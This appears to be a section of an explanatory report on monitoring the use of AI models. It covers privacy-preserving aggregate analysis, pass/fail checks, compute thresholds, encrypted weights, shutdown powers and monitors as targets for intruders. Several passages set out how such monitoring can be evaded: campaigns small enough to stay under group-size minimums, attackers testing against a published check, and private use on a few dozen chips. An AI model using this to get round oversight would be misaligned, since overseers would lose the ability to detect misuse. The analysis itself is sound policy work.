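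Aggregate analysis is meant to find patterns without exposing individuals. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which an AI summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar ones. Staff see only groups that include enough different people. The groups can reveal a new kind of misuse, but the minimum size can hide a small campaign. If the system showed only groups of at least 1,000 users, a criminal gang with 20 accounts might never appear. A lower minimum would reveal more gangs, but it would also reveal more about innocent people. To stop a gang, staff would also have to trace the pattern back to particular accounts, which would end those users' anonymity.

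Another approach is to run automatic checks inside the protected environment and release only a verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest this for inspecting secret models, because a "pass" or "fail" carries very little information. At one bit per test, copying a two-terabyte model would take 16 trillion tests.

This protects people much less than it protects model weights, because a single bit could disclose that someone has asked about an abortion or criticised the government. Users therefore also need assurance about what the check looks for. If the operator publishes the check, attackers can test their attacks against it. Independent experts could inspect a secret check on users' behalf, but Harack and colleagues accept that such inspections may never be perfect.

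False alarms are also harder to correct when nobody is allowed to read the conversation. The company could ask a flagged customer to release it for review, but an attacker and some honest customers would refuse.

### Systems that nobody can monitor

Checks on computing power miss most private use of existing models because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold the weights of a two-terabyte model. If the weights were compressed tenfold, they would fit on three. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, so a thief or criminal group with a few dozen chips would be far below that scale.

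Lowering the threshold would help, but it would make monitoring much more burdensome. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so thorough monitoring would have to include gaming computers. Exempting them makes an agreement much easier to carry out, but leaves a significant share of AI work without oversight.

Small models are a growing part of this gap. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a project that needs 4,000 chips today would need only 500 in two years. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that monitoring can keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that defenders can prepare before others have the same abilities.

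Two of the proposed layers, chip features and network taps, might cover even small uses of a closed model if its weights were encrypted so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. The encryption would have to be in place before anyone stole the weights, and it cannot work for weights that are already public. When an attacker uses such a model, the organisation under attack may be the only one able to notice. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible.

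### Abuse of monitoring

People tell AI services about their health, legal problems and politics. A government could use a system built for finding hackers to look for journalists' sources. Several large cloud providers also develop AI models, and they could abuse the information that identity checks and workload reports would give them about their competitors. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects that Microsoft's proposals would shut out smaller rivals.

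The power to stop an AI system raises similar concerns. A House bill from July 2026 would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). An order could stop a dangerous model, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed that a government may use such power without publishing its evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves.

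Supporters of monitoring propose other safeguards, which work in different situations. Checking only users of thousands of chips spares nearly everyone, but it doesn't stop a developer from reading ordinary conversations. Warrants suit requests for one suspect's records better than automatic scanning, which happens before there is a suspect. The law could still require a warrant before the company passes a flagged conversation to the police. Independent auditors could examine the log of what staff searched for and why, without reading most of the conversations.

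Deletion limits the damage from every kind of abuse. A service could delete every session except those its detector flags, but it would lose the evidence of any attack the detector missed. Because attacks are rare, most of the sessions it kept would still belong to honest customers. Keeping everything for a short fixed period and flagged sessions for longer is a reasonable compromise, as long as people can find out that the service has kept their conversations and can object.

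### The monitor as a target

A monitoring system collects sensitive records in one place and often has privileged access to the machines it monitors. In the Fireworks AI case, stored records of coding agents' work contained credentials that the intruders could use elsewhere.

Telephone companies have had this problem for decades. In about 2004, intruders in Vodafone Greece's network used its built-in wiretapping functions to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US agencies confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that the authorities had requested under court orders.

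Chip tracking raises the same worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would add weaknesses to the chips and endanger the systems that use them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, so a chip maker could apparently still add one.

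For verification between states, Baker and colleagues recommend simple monitoring devices with public designs that both countries have examined. Each country would also scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for hidden parts.

A company can reduce the danger by storing fewer records and by separating the monitoring system from the one that acts. If the monitor receives its data through a data diode, an intruder who takes over the monitor can read the records but cannot send commands back. The monitor also cannot block an attack itself, so it has to alert a person or another system that can.
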